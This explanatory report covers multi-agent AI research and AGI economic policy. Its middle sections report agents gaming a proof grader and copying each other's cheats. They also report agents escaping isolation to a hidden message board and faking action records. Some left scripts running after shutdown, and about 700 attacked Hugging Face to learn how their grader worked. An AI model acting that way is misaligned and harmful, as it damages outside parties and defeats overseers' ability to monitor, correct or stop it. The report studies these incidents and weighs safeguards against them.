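*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, reported one of the best-known comparisons between a group of agents and a single agent. A group in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test of research tasks. The group also used far more compute. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic added that moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7. These results fit the single-model view rather well.

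Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran a fairer test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions, teams with a coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of a task.

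Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, explain this with the theory of networks of computers. They found that teams of models follow classical laws of distributed computing, with the structure of the task setting how far extra members help. The best known of these laws is Amdahl's. If a fraction p of a job can be split among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

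1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Adding agents speeds up only the part of a job that can be divided, because one agent must do the rest alone. If 90 per cent of a job is divisible, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. If only half is divisible, ten agents finish it 1.8 times as fast, and the limit is two.

The most favourable results for groups come from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave agents no roles, only a shared directory for exchanging findings, and compared each team with the best result from the same number of isolated agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, a communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of isolated agents about four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. On a problem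 of packing irregular shapes, four communicating copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, against 0.893 for isolated copies and 0.894 for the previous record. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognised handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Isolated copies needed 3,160 bytes, and the best human entry was 2,461 bytes.

In the last two cases, communication between identical models turned a result short of the record into a new record, and that gain is hard to attribute to compute alone. But these comparisons are between the middle and top rows of the table above. The bottom row, one agent with good notes and the whole budget, is harder to beat. Park and colleagues also warn that isolated agents may do better when compute is short or when nobody can clearly measure progress. Both conditions are common in ordinary work. A team can see at once from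 a byte count whether an idea has helped, but it may need years to find out whether a business strategy works.

The same benchmark provides the best evidence for the single-model view. The largest team Park and colleagues tested, 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, scored 62.7 per cent, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The task sets and scoring may differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that a better model probably helped far more here than a bigger team.

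Small comparisons can mislead. Jozefiak had five agents with different roles and information compete against five clones over 14 nights and 4,130 forecasts. The varied group won on nine nights. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probability forecasts, was 0.0225, against 0.0275 for the clones (lower is better). If each night were a coin toss, the varied group would still win nine or more about a fifth of the time. Jozefiak then discovered that he had got a base rate wrong by a factor of 15, and that giving the same forecast every time would have tied with both groups.

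A more decisive experiment would give the same total compute to one agent, a team of clones and a team of different models, let the single agent run as long as it needed, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. A shrinking lead for the teams would favour the single-model view. If the teams kept a lead on tasks that were not easy to divide, Bratton and colleagues would have a much stronger case than they can make from the history of life.

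### Consequences for testing models

Two of the institute's three directors have now co-written essays that stress coordination. Manyika co-wrote the one on symbiotic intelligence, and Legg co-wrote *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). The second essay argues that AI will transform the economy only when agents pass certain thresholds of coordination, and that tests of AI working alone do not capture this.

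Hassabis's plan, by contrast, uses benchmark scores to decide which *models* to cover. A company could in principle combine several models that each score below the threshold into a system well above it, and the testers would have no reason to look at any of them.

Even a single agent's score can depend on its harness, the software around the model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested it with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If regulators had set the threshold at 80 per cent, Astra would have been covered only with the adapter.

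## How groups of agents behave and who should govern them

Testing models one at a time can also miss bad habits they pick up from each other. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind came across a case of this in an experiment, which the institute's essay *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* is based on. They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and had not set out to test whether agents would cheat, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*.

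### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

The researchers staged a simulated conference of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had a mathematical persona and its own computing environment. Together they had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The conjectures ranged from simple problems to open ones, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

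The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and threatened zero credit for any attempt to bypass the checks, but only the grader enforced these rules. The agents could also report bugs and grievances through a private channel, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

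The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, which was stuck because of a bug in the grader, got around it and found a much bigger flaw. An agent could change what the symbols in a problem meant, which made a hard conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the fake proofs, and the library published them. Other agents opened the files looking for ideas and worked out the trick, the technology site tbreak reports. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

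Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Since there were 100 agents, each count is also a percentage.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the exploit |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working without learning of it |

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the exploit, and 14 of them, or 37 per cent, used it. The overall cheating rate of 14 per cent therefore makes the group look more honest than it was. The other 62 agents might have cheated at a higher or lower rate, but the problems ran out before they had the choice.

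### Why the objectors failed

The agents that switched to faking proofs had seen fake proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threat of zero credit would not be carried out. Honest work also put them at a disadvantage, because a problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a proof. An agent could work on a real proof for half an hour and then lose the problem to a rival's fake one. According to Clark, some agents gave up on honest work after this happened to them repeatedly.

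The whistleblowers tried nearly every way they had to object to the cheating. Prover-beta filed bug reports, warned other agents privately, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Prover-rho protested on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Prover-phi guessed that the exercise might be an alignment test, and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Others proposed fixes to the grader.

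None of this worked, because the objectors could not reject a proof, delete a file from the library or return a problem to the pool, and the people who could were not reading the complaints. Prover-beta's boycott probably even helped the cheats a little by leaving them one fewer rival.

The experiment is good evidence of how the exploit spread, because the researchers could follow it from prover-theta's file into the library and then into other agents' proofs. But it was a single run, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen. In another run, nobody might have found the flaw, or the agent that found it might have reported it. The 100 agents don't count as 100 separate observations, since they were all reacting to the same event. Paglieri and colleagues had no comparison group without a library, or without competition for problems, so they can't say how much either contributed.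 The converts wrote down their reasons, but models don't always state their real reasons.

### What agents do after seeing a cheat

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School has since run the comparisons that the DeepMind experiment lacked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, counting some agents again in each round. *Reward hacking* is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid preregistered the experiments, putting the plan on record before collecting the data so that a flattering analysis could not be chosen afterwards.

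The agents did programming exercises that came with a faulty automated test. They had instructions not to bypass it and could report the fault instead, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), a news summary of the study.

| Comparison | Cheated after exposure | Cheated without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same task: a teammate's accepted cheat, or only legitimate work | 94% | 4% |
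| New task: an accepted cheat earlier, or an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents: a cheating neighbour, or none | 44% | 2% |

The comparison in the top row is by far the best evidence that seeing a cheat *causes* cheating, because the experimenter controlled what the agents saw. It makes it more likely that the library led some of Paglieri's agents to cheat, rather than just saving time for agents that would have cheated anyway.

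Other experiments changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer was rejecting the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents still cheated. Publishing violations to keep agents honest may therefore also show them how to cheat, even if the listed cheats failed.

The network result is slightly weaker evidence of cause because, after the first round, whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended on what the agents around it had done, which the experimenter no longer controlled. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds, and warnings from honest agents limited the spread. So prover-rho may have been right to protest in public, although a warning about an exploit also reveals to everyone that one exists.

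Most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so they measure how readily agents copy cheating better than how often they start it themselves. But when Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The experiments were short and controlled, so they can't show whether agents that work together for days behave the same way, or what happens when the reward for cheating is bigger than a passed test.

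### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted for days. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. The three researchers published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

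OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store from which they all installed software. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had meant to keep every agent isolated from the others.

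The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without breaking into anything, and they could have scored full marks by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

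Unlike the converts in the DeepMind experiment, who were losing to rivals, the agents on the message board joined the attack because they thought it would help their "peers". They did so despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents near the end of their runs risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A leading coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and recruiters pressured agents that had little left to lose. So removing competition between agents would not be enough to prevent this kind of cheating, and training them to help one another might make it worse.

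An inquiry after the event can establish what happened and in what order, but not what the agents would have done without the message board. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack took part in it, which looks similar to the 94 per cent in the table. But METR's data covered only agents that had used the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that these agents were probably looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they may have been easier to persuade than most.

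The inquiry did not cover how the models' training had led to the behaviour, but one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from strangers. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on. The investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

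The Cooperative AI Foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm. In the DeepMind experiment, 24 out of 100 agents objected. Gemini may be more likely to object than OpenAI's research model was. The difference may also arise because Paglieri's agents had an official place to complain, or because they had not come together by looking for a way to cheat. Nobody has run the two models under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

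### Proposals for governing agent communities

Researchers at Google DeepMind had been working on rules for groups of agents before either event. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AGI did emerge from a network of agents, people might not notice at first. It calls for safeguards on how agents deal with one another as well as on each agent. An earlier paper that Tomašev co-wrote, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), distinguishes economies of agents by whether somebody designed them and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily activity inside them affects the human economy. Tomašev and his co-authors think the world is drifting towards a permeable economy that nobody designed. They suggest that higher-risk industries might have to test their agents in a sealed economy first.

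In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, and Harry Law, formerly of Google DeepMind, use a story about fishing to explain why good agents may not be enough. A hundred fishing boats hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch, so next time fewer will turn back. The converts in the DeepMind experiment behaved much like this. Among people, law and reputation give those who turn back some protection, and Bariach and Law think developers should work as hard on equivalents for agents as on training individual models.

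Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed proposals. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, so that somebody could always be held responsible. A tamper-proof log would record what agents did. Each entry would contain a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

The agents on the message board adopted a similar safeguard after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. They began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. METR also found faked records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. A chained log would not have helped much there, because it protects entries from later changes but doesn't ensure that they were true when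 written. Preventing false entries requires keeping the log out of the agents' reach from the start.

Reputation and money would give agents, or at least their owners, a reason to behave. An agent that broke the rules would lose access to the market. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would have to deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had been malicious or negligent. This depends on how well the overseer judges. The DeepMind experiment already used a sanction of this type, the threat of zero credit, but prover-theta fooled the grader that decided when to apply it.

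Other rules would charge agents for the harm they cause. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents that fill a shared database with near-duplicates, making it worse for everyone. The fee for a new entry could rise with its similarity to existing ones, so an agent would pay a lot to add something 95 per cent redundant. Small taxes on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that competition could weaken safety. Checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

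### Limiting who can talk to whom

Tomašev and colleagues would also divide agents into compartments and make them communicate across the boundaries through monitored gateways. A rough calculation shows why this could matter. If k other agents see each cheat, and a fraction q of those copy it, then each cheat leads to about k × q new ones. Cheating grows when

k × q > 1.

In the DeepMind experiment, any of the other 99 agents could open a file in the library, so the exploit could spread even if slightly more than 1 per cent of them copied it. If each agent could see the work of only four others, more than 25 per cent would have to copy it for it to spread. At the 44 per cent rate in Vaid's networks, three neighbours per agent would be enough. Real spread would be slower, because the calculation ignores warnings and counts agents more than once if they share neighbours.

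But good ideas spread by the same route, so a company that splits its agents into small groups loses part of the gain that Park and colleagues found from sharing.

Agents may also find a way round the limits. After a software outage early in July, OpenAI replaced the shared store, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the following afternoon. In mid-June, agents that appear to have been OpenAI's were allowed to read the internet but not post to it, yet they left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and techniques for evading their restrictions. Drawing on the DeepMind paper, Clark suggests giving agents an official channel, since they tend to improvise one anyway. That seems sensible because people can watch a channel they know about, although Paglieri's agents had official channels and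 their complaints still went unread.

### Stopping a group

Tomašev and colleagues want authorised human overseers to be able to halt one agent or the whole market as a last resort, and to restart it safely if the alarm turns out to be false. Some automated systems would have the same power, because agents can act faster than people can read.

Stopping an agent is difficult because its overseers also have to find whatever it has started elsewhere. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case left scripts that would send information to the message board after the agents had shut down. Agents were also running commands on a computing environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, where OpenAI could not simply switch them off. Most of the agents in the attack stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on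 13 July.

Even OpenAI's new system for halting jobs needs somebody to give the order. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people asked to approve every important action could be overwhelmed by the volume, or manipulated. They therefore rely on several layers of protection that fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss 10 per cent of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one violation in 10,000 gets past all four. But layers that depend on AI overseers built from the same model could all miss the same 10 per cent. Companies will be tempted to use one model throughout because it is cheaper and simpler.

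### Would a circuit breaker have stopped the exploit?

The DeepMind experiment had simple versions of several of these proposals. Its agents had fixed names, its library kept a public record of every accepted proof, and its leaderboard served as a kind of reputation system. All three depended on the grader, so once prover-theta had beaten the grader, they rewarded the agents that cheated. The exploit also spread through the public record.

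The experiment had no *circuit breaker*, an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when something looks wrong, as stock exchanges have for crashes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers such as a sudden rise in activity. But the agents' rate did not quite double when they began faking solutions. They had solved 37 problems honestly in 57 minutes, or one every 92 seconds, and then faked 34 in 27 minutes, or one every 48 seconds. A breaker set to trip at twice the earlier average might never have tripped, and one set much lower would have stopped the agents whenever they worked quickly for a few minutes. A better trigger would account for difficulty. The agents had presumably solved the easiest problems first, so their pace should have been falling, and a run of solutions to open conjectures would be suspicious at any speed.

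Complaints would have made another good trigger. The library could have been set to freeze as soon as five agents reported the same fault. With 24 objectors, this would have happened eventually. If the fifth report had come ten minutes after the exploit appeared, and the fake proofs had arrived at an even pace, about 13 would have got through and the freeze would have saved the other 21 problems. If the objectors had taken half an hour to notice, the freeze would have saved none. A losing agent could also file false reports to hold up its rivals. Penalizing false reports would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest agents that were not quite sure.

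When the agents restarted, the organisers would have had to delete the fake proofs and repair the grader. Marking the proofs "rejected" would not have been enough, judging by Vaid's results. A circuit breaker would probably have limited the damage, but only if it had a well-chosen trigger and people were ready to act on it.

It might have been better to keep each accepted proof out of the library until a second checker without the same flaw had approved it. Prover-theta could still have cheated, but nobody would have found the trick there. Cheats could still have shared it in private messages, as the paper reports they later did. Anthropic used a similar arrangement when it set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. This requires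 extra computing and some delay, which most companies could accept for mathematics but fewer would accept for customer service.

### Better models or better rules?

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether safety depends mainly on how developers train each model or on the rules for how models interact.

The experiments give considerable support to the believers in rules. The share of agents that cheated rose from 4 to 94 per cent when only their teammates' past behaviour changed. Paglieri's agents all had the same weights, yet some became cheats and others became whistleblowers. Telling agents to behave seems to have little effect. In tests, apparently from 2025, reported in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents cheated 80 per cent of the time both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. Asking them to use only the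 methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised the figure to 95 per cent.

Bariach and Law add that nobody will ever control the training of every agent. Even a perfectly honest Gemini would meet agents from less careful companies, and some that people had made dishonest on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the design of the market as the main layer of protection and the safety of each agent as the second. They think regulating dealings between agents, which people can observe, may be easier than aligning the hidden workings of a single mind.

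But models also behave very differently under the same rules. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, while other models were considerably more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared closely related models on identical tasks and linked reinforcement learning to more cheating, so developers' training choices seem to matter a good deal. Rules for agents are also mostly software, which agents are getting good at breaking. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, faked records and tried to tamper with the grading. A rule restrains an agent only if the agent can't break it or isn't inclined to, so more will depend on agents' inclinations as they become more capable.

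The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because weak rules raise the standard that the models have to meet. If Opus 5.5 cheated in none of the 84 trials, that would be an excellent result, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb its true rate could still be about 3.5 per cent. Among 100 agents with that rate, the chance that at least one cheats is 97 per cent. If the others can all see a cheat and copy it at the same rate, k × q, the average number of agents who copy it, is about 3.5 and the cheating spreads. If only four neighbours can see each agent's work, k × q is 0.14 and the cheating dies out. To use an open library safely, a developer would have to show a copying rate below 1 per cent, which takes about 300 trials without a failure, and repeat those trials for each new kind of incentive to cheat.

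A good test would be to run the DeepMind experiment many times with several models, changing one rule at a time. Researchers could vary whether the library has a delay, whether anybody reads complaints, and whether problems disappear once an agent has solved them. If the choice of model made more difference than any of the rules, developers should put most of their effort into training. If every model cheated under bad rules and few did under good ones, the rules would deserve at least as much attention as Tomašev and colleagues now give them.

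Who should be in charge depends on where the agents meet. When a company runs its own swarm, it controls the training, the rules and the off switch, and can reasonably be held responsible for all three. On the open internet, agents from many companies will deal with one another, and each company will control only its own. Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents with verified owners, give trained and certified human overseers the authority to intervene, and add legal liability, insurance and common international standards. They list the risk that somebody captures the market's infrastructure among the problems to solve. The body that Hassabis proposes could test before a model goes on sale whether it deceives people, but to detect what happened in those 27 minutes, it would also have to inspect the places where models work together.

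## Economic policy and global access

Agents could put a lot of people out of work even if they never cheated. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing such disruption. Julian Jacobs is an economist at Google DeepMind, and Alex Imas directs its work on the economics of AGI. They believe that society already has the tools to shape AGI's economic effects, and that the problem is choosing among them.

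### Four tests for an economic policy

Jacobs and Imas judge policies by four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. These criteria often conflict. A generous benefit that a minister could withdraw at any time would do well on welfare but badly on agency, because recipients would have little power over the minister. A retraining course is easy to set up, but it is not durable if AI can do the new job before students have learned it.

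Economists have proposed far more than eleven policies. Most of them do one of four things.

| What the policy does | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports income | Unemployment insurance, negative income tax, basic income | Helps people soon after they lose pay | Needs taxes that still bring in money when wages fall |
| Spreads ownership | Public investment fund, shares for employees | Pays more as profits grow | Pays little at first |
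| Helps workers move | Retraining, moving grants, insurance against a pay cut | Costs little and keeps people in work | Fails if there are no jobs to move to |
| Changes taxes | Lower payroll taxes, higher taxes on profits, land or consumption | Protects government revenue | Companies may move their profits abroad |

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies differently, into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. The brakes are the most controversial, since they would slow the spread of AI itself. Anthropic, which published its own framework in June, points out that a company that slows down alone loses its customers to those that don't, so a brake has to apply to the whole industry.

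### The negative income tax

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper with the same title as the essay, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. The payment is

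payment = G − t × earnings,

where G is the amount a person with no earnings receives, and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Suppose G is $12,000 a year and t is 50 per cent. A person with no job gets $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 and ends up with $17,000. The payments stop at earnings of $24,000.

The scheme is attractive because nobody has to predict how bad the disruption will be. If five million people who used to earn more than $24,000 lose all their earnings, it costs an extra $60 billion a year. If 50 million do, it costs an extra $600 billion, and Congress doesn't have to pass anything new. A basic income of $12,000 for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year from the first day, although the government could recover most of that through higher taxes on the better-off.

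The paper describes this as a "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the situation that actually arises. The following scores, out of ten, are invented.

| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if it is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 7 | 2 |
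| Full basic income | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The negative income tax is close to the best policy in every scenario here, though never the best, which is a good reason to choose it if nobody can say which scenario is more likely. Someone 95 per cent sure that the disruption would be mild should still prefer retraining, which would score 8.6 on average, against 7.95 for the negative income tax.

Real scores are much harder to get, and the researchers used an automated system of several agents to produce theirs. This let them compare 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild shocks to an economy that no longer needs labour. But these scores are closer to an expert's opinion than to a measurement.

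The US government ran four experiments with negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982, and people who received the payments worked somewhat less than those who did not. This is a real drawback when employers need workers, but it would be a smaller one in an economy with little work to do. Money alone would not replace the other things people get from a job, which is a subject of another of the institute's essays, *What is work for?*. A more practical difficulty is that a designer who loses a job in March needs help in April, but tax offices usually settle accounts once a year.

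### What to do now and what to hold back

In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine four scenarios for AI's effect on the economy. They conclude that policies robust across scenarios would be "especially valuable". This robustness is close to what Jacobs and Imas mean by durability.

By that standard, the case for acting now is strongest for payment systems. A government that can already calculate a negative income tax monthly could raise G within weeks of a crisis, whereas building the system from scratch might take years. The case is also strong for better unemployment insurance, since it would be useful in an ordinary recession.

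Anthropic ties its policies to the size of the disruption, and each tier is meant to allow time to judge whether the next is needed. In what the company calls the 10% scenario, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance, along with help for particular industries and relief for basic needs. Anthropic would consider a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or an equity-sharing scheme only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and it is less certain about the right response in that case.

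Waiting makes sense for a full basic income, which is expensive and easy to start once the payment system exists. It makes less sense for a public fund that buys shares, because once everyone can see that AI companies will dominate the economy, share prices will already reflect it.

### A public fund that owns part of the AI industry

Suppose the United States sets up a fund that owns shares in AI companies and divides the dividends equally among adults. The calculation needs five assumptions:

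- The companies together make $1 trillion a year after tax. All American corporations now make roughly $3.5 trillion.
- The fund owns 10 per cent of them.
- The companies pay out half of their profits and reinvest the rest.
- There are 270 million adults.
- The companies gave the fund its shares free, under a new law, and running the fund costs nothing.

The annual payment to each adult is then

$1 trillion × 10% × 50% ÷ 270 million = $185.

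If the profits are half as large, it is $93. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the payment has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. But Alaska has a lot of oil and fewer than a million people.

| Profits of AI companies | Fund's share | Yearly payment | Payment if profits are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $185 | $93 |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $926 | $463 |
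| $5 trillion | 50% | $4,630 | $2,315 |

Even the payment in the bottom row would be too small to live on. If the public owned half the industry, a payment of $12,000 would require profits of about $13 trillion, or about two-fifths of what the United States now produces in a year. A fund is therefore a poor response to the layoffs of the next few years. It is more like an insurance policy that pays a lot only if AI takes over a large part of the economy.

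The assumption that the shares are free matters more than the level of profits. If the government had to buy them at 25 times annual profits, a tenth of the industry would cost $2.5 trillion. Borrowing that at 4 per cent would cost $100 billion a year, twice the dividends. If profits and share prices then halved, the fund would owe $2.5 trillion on shares worth $1.25 trillion, and there would be no dividend. Free shares avoid this debt because existing shareholders bear the cost, but those shareholders would probably fight the law in Congress and in court.

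A fund could also own the wrong companies. If AI developers compete hard, the price of AI will fall, and most of the gain will go to the banks, hospitals and shops that use it. A fund that held only AI companies would miss that gain. One that owned 10 per cent of every American company would share in the gains whichever companies made them, and would pay about $650 a year at today's profits.

Few people gain directly from shares. The richest tenth of Americans owned 93 per cent of US equity in 2024. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals for sharing wealth with everyone after AGI. It matters who controls the capital as well as who receives the income. A public fund with half the votes in an AI company could choose its directors. Depending on who appoints the fund's managers, this could give citizens some power over the technology or give a president a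 great deal.

### Could AI profits pay for a basic income?

A government could tax the companies instead of owning them. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) gives a formula for how productive AI must become before its profits can pay for a basic income worth 11 per cent of GDP, with no other new taxes and no new jobs for people. By this formula, AI must be five to six times as productive as existing automation. The model assumes that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another.

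The threshold depends heavily on taxes. The public now receives about 15 per cent of the profits on such capital, according to the paper, and raising this to 33 per cent would halve the required productivity. If the basic income takes 11 per cent of GDP, AI profits have to equal 73 per cent of GDP when the government collects 15 per cent of them, and a third of GDP when it collects 33 per cent. Both figures are much larger than the pre-tax profits of all American companies today, which are about an eighth of GDP.

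"Five to six times" describes an economy in which AI capital receives a large part of all income, which is further from today's economy than it may sound. The present tax system would no longer work. Income and payroll taxes bring in about five-sixths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If wages shrank, the government would need to tax consumption, profits, or things that cannot move or multiply, such as land and radio spectrum. Eventually even a consumption tax might fail, because AI systems could use a growing share of resources for purposes that no human consumer pays for.

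### What the American economy looked like in late 2026

None of this had happened by October 2026, when Imas wrote that the wider economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what agents can do. But the unemployment rate might not show an early effect on jobs. If companies stop hiring but keep their staff, unemployment rises slowly, and graduates who give up looking for work and return to university do not count as unemployed.

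Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI doesn't solve the problem. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may leave posts empty because of AI and not say so.

Building data centres creates jobs too, but most of them will end when the buildings are finished. They also require different skills and can be in different places, so a graphic designer in Chicago is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas.

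The building work also adds less to GDP than it costs, because imported equipment doesn't count towards American output. If a company spends $300 million on foreign chips and $100 million on local builders, only the $100 million adds to GDP.

These effects come from building AI, whereas the argument over AGI is about what happens when companies use it.

Imas explains the lack of change partly by arguing that economists should look at whole organisations instead of single agents. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the essay on coordination thresholds, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that companies exist because arranging everything through the market is costly. A company stops growing when running it costs more than using the market. If agents could coordinate at almost no cost, that limit would disappear, and a few companies could become far larger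 than any today.

Imas expects the effect of AI to appear in wages before it appears in employment. If he is right, low unemployment is weak evidence that AI is not affecting the labor market.

The best-known study of young workers suggests the opposite. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers, while their pay had hardly changed. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring juniors than to cut salaries. Interest rates also rose sharply in the same period, which badly hurt technology companies, so AI may not explain all of the fall.

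### The case for ordinary adjustment

Many economists expect AI to change jobs much as earlier machines did, and they often cite cash machines. After American banks installed hundreds of thousands of them, each branch needed about a third fewer tellers. But branches became cheaper to run, so the banks opened more, and the total number of tellers kept rising for years.

The general argument is that a job consists of many tasks, and automating some of them makes the rest more valuable. Suppose a report takes ten hours, one for each of ten tasks, and AI takes over nine of the tasks. A person can now finish ten reports in the time one used to take. If customers want more than ten times as many reports at the lower price, employment rises. If they want only three times as many, employment falls by 70 per cent, and the displaced workers have to find other work.

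Historically, workers displaced by technology have found new work. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. New technology also spreads slowly, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from it. RAND models a "Tool World" of this kind, in which AI remains a collection of specialised systems that make people more productive.

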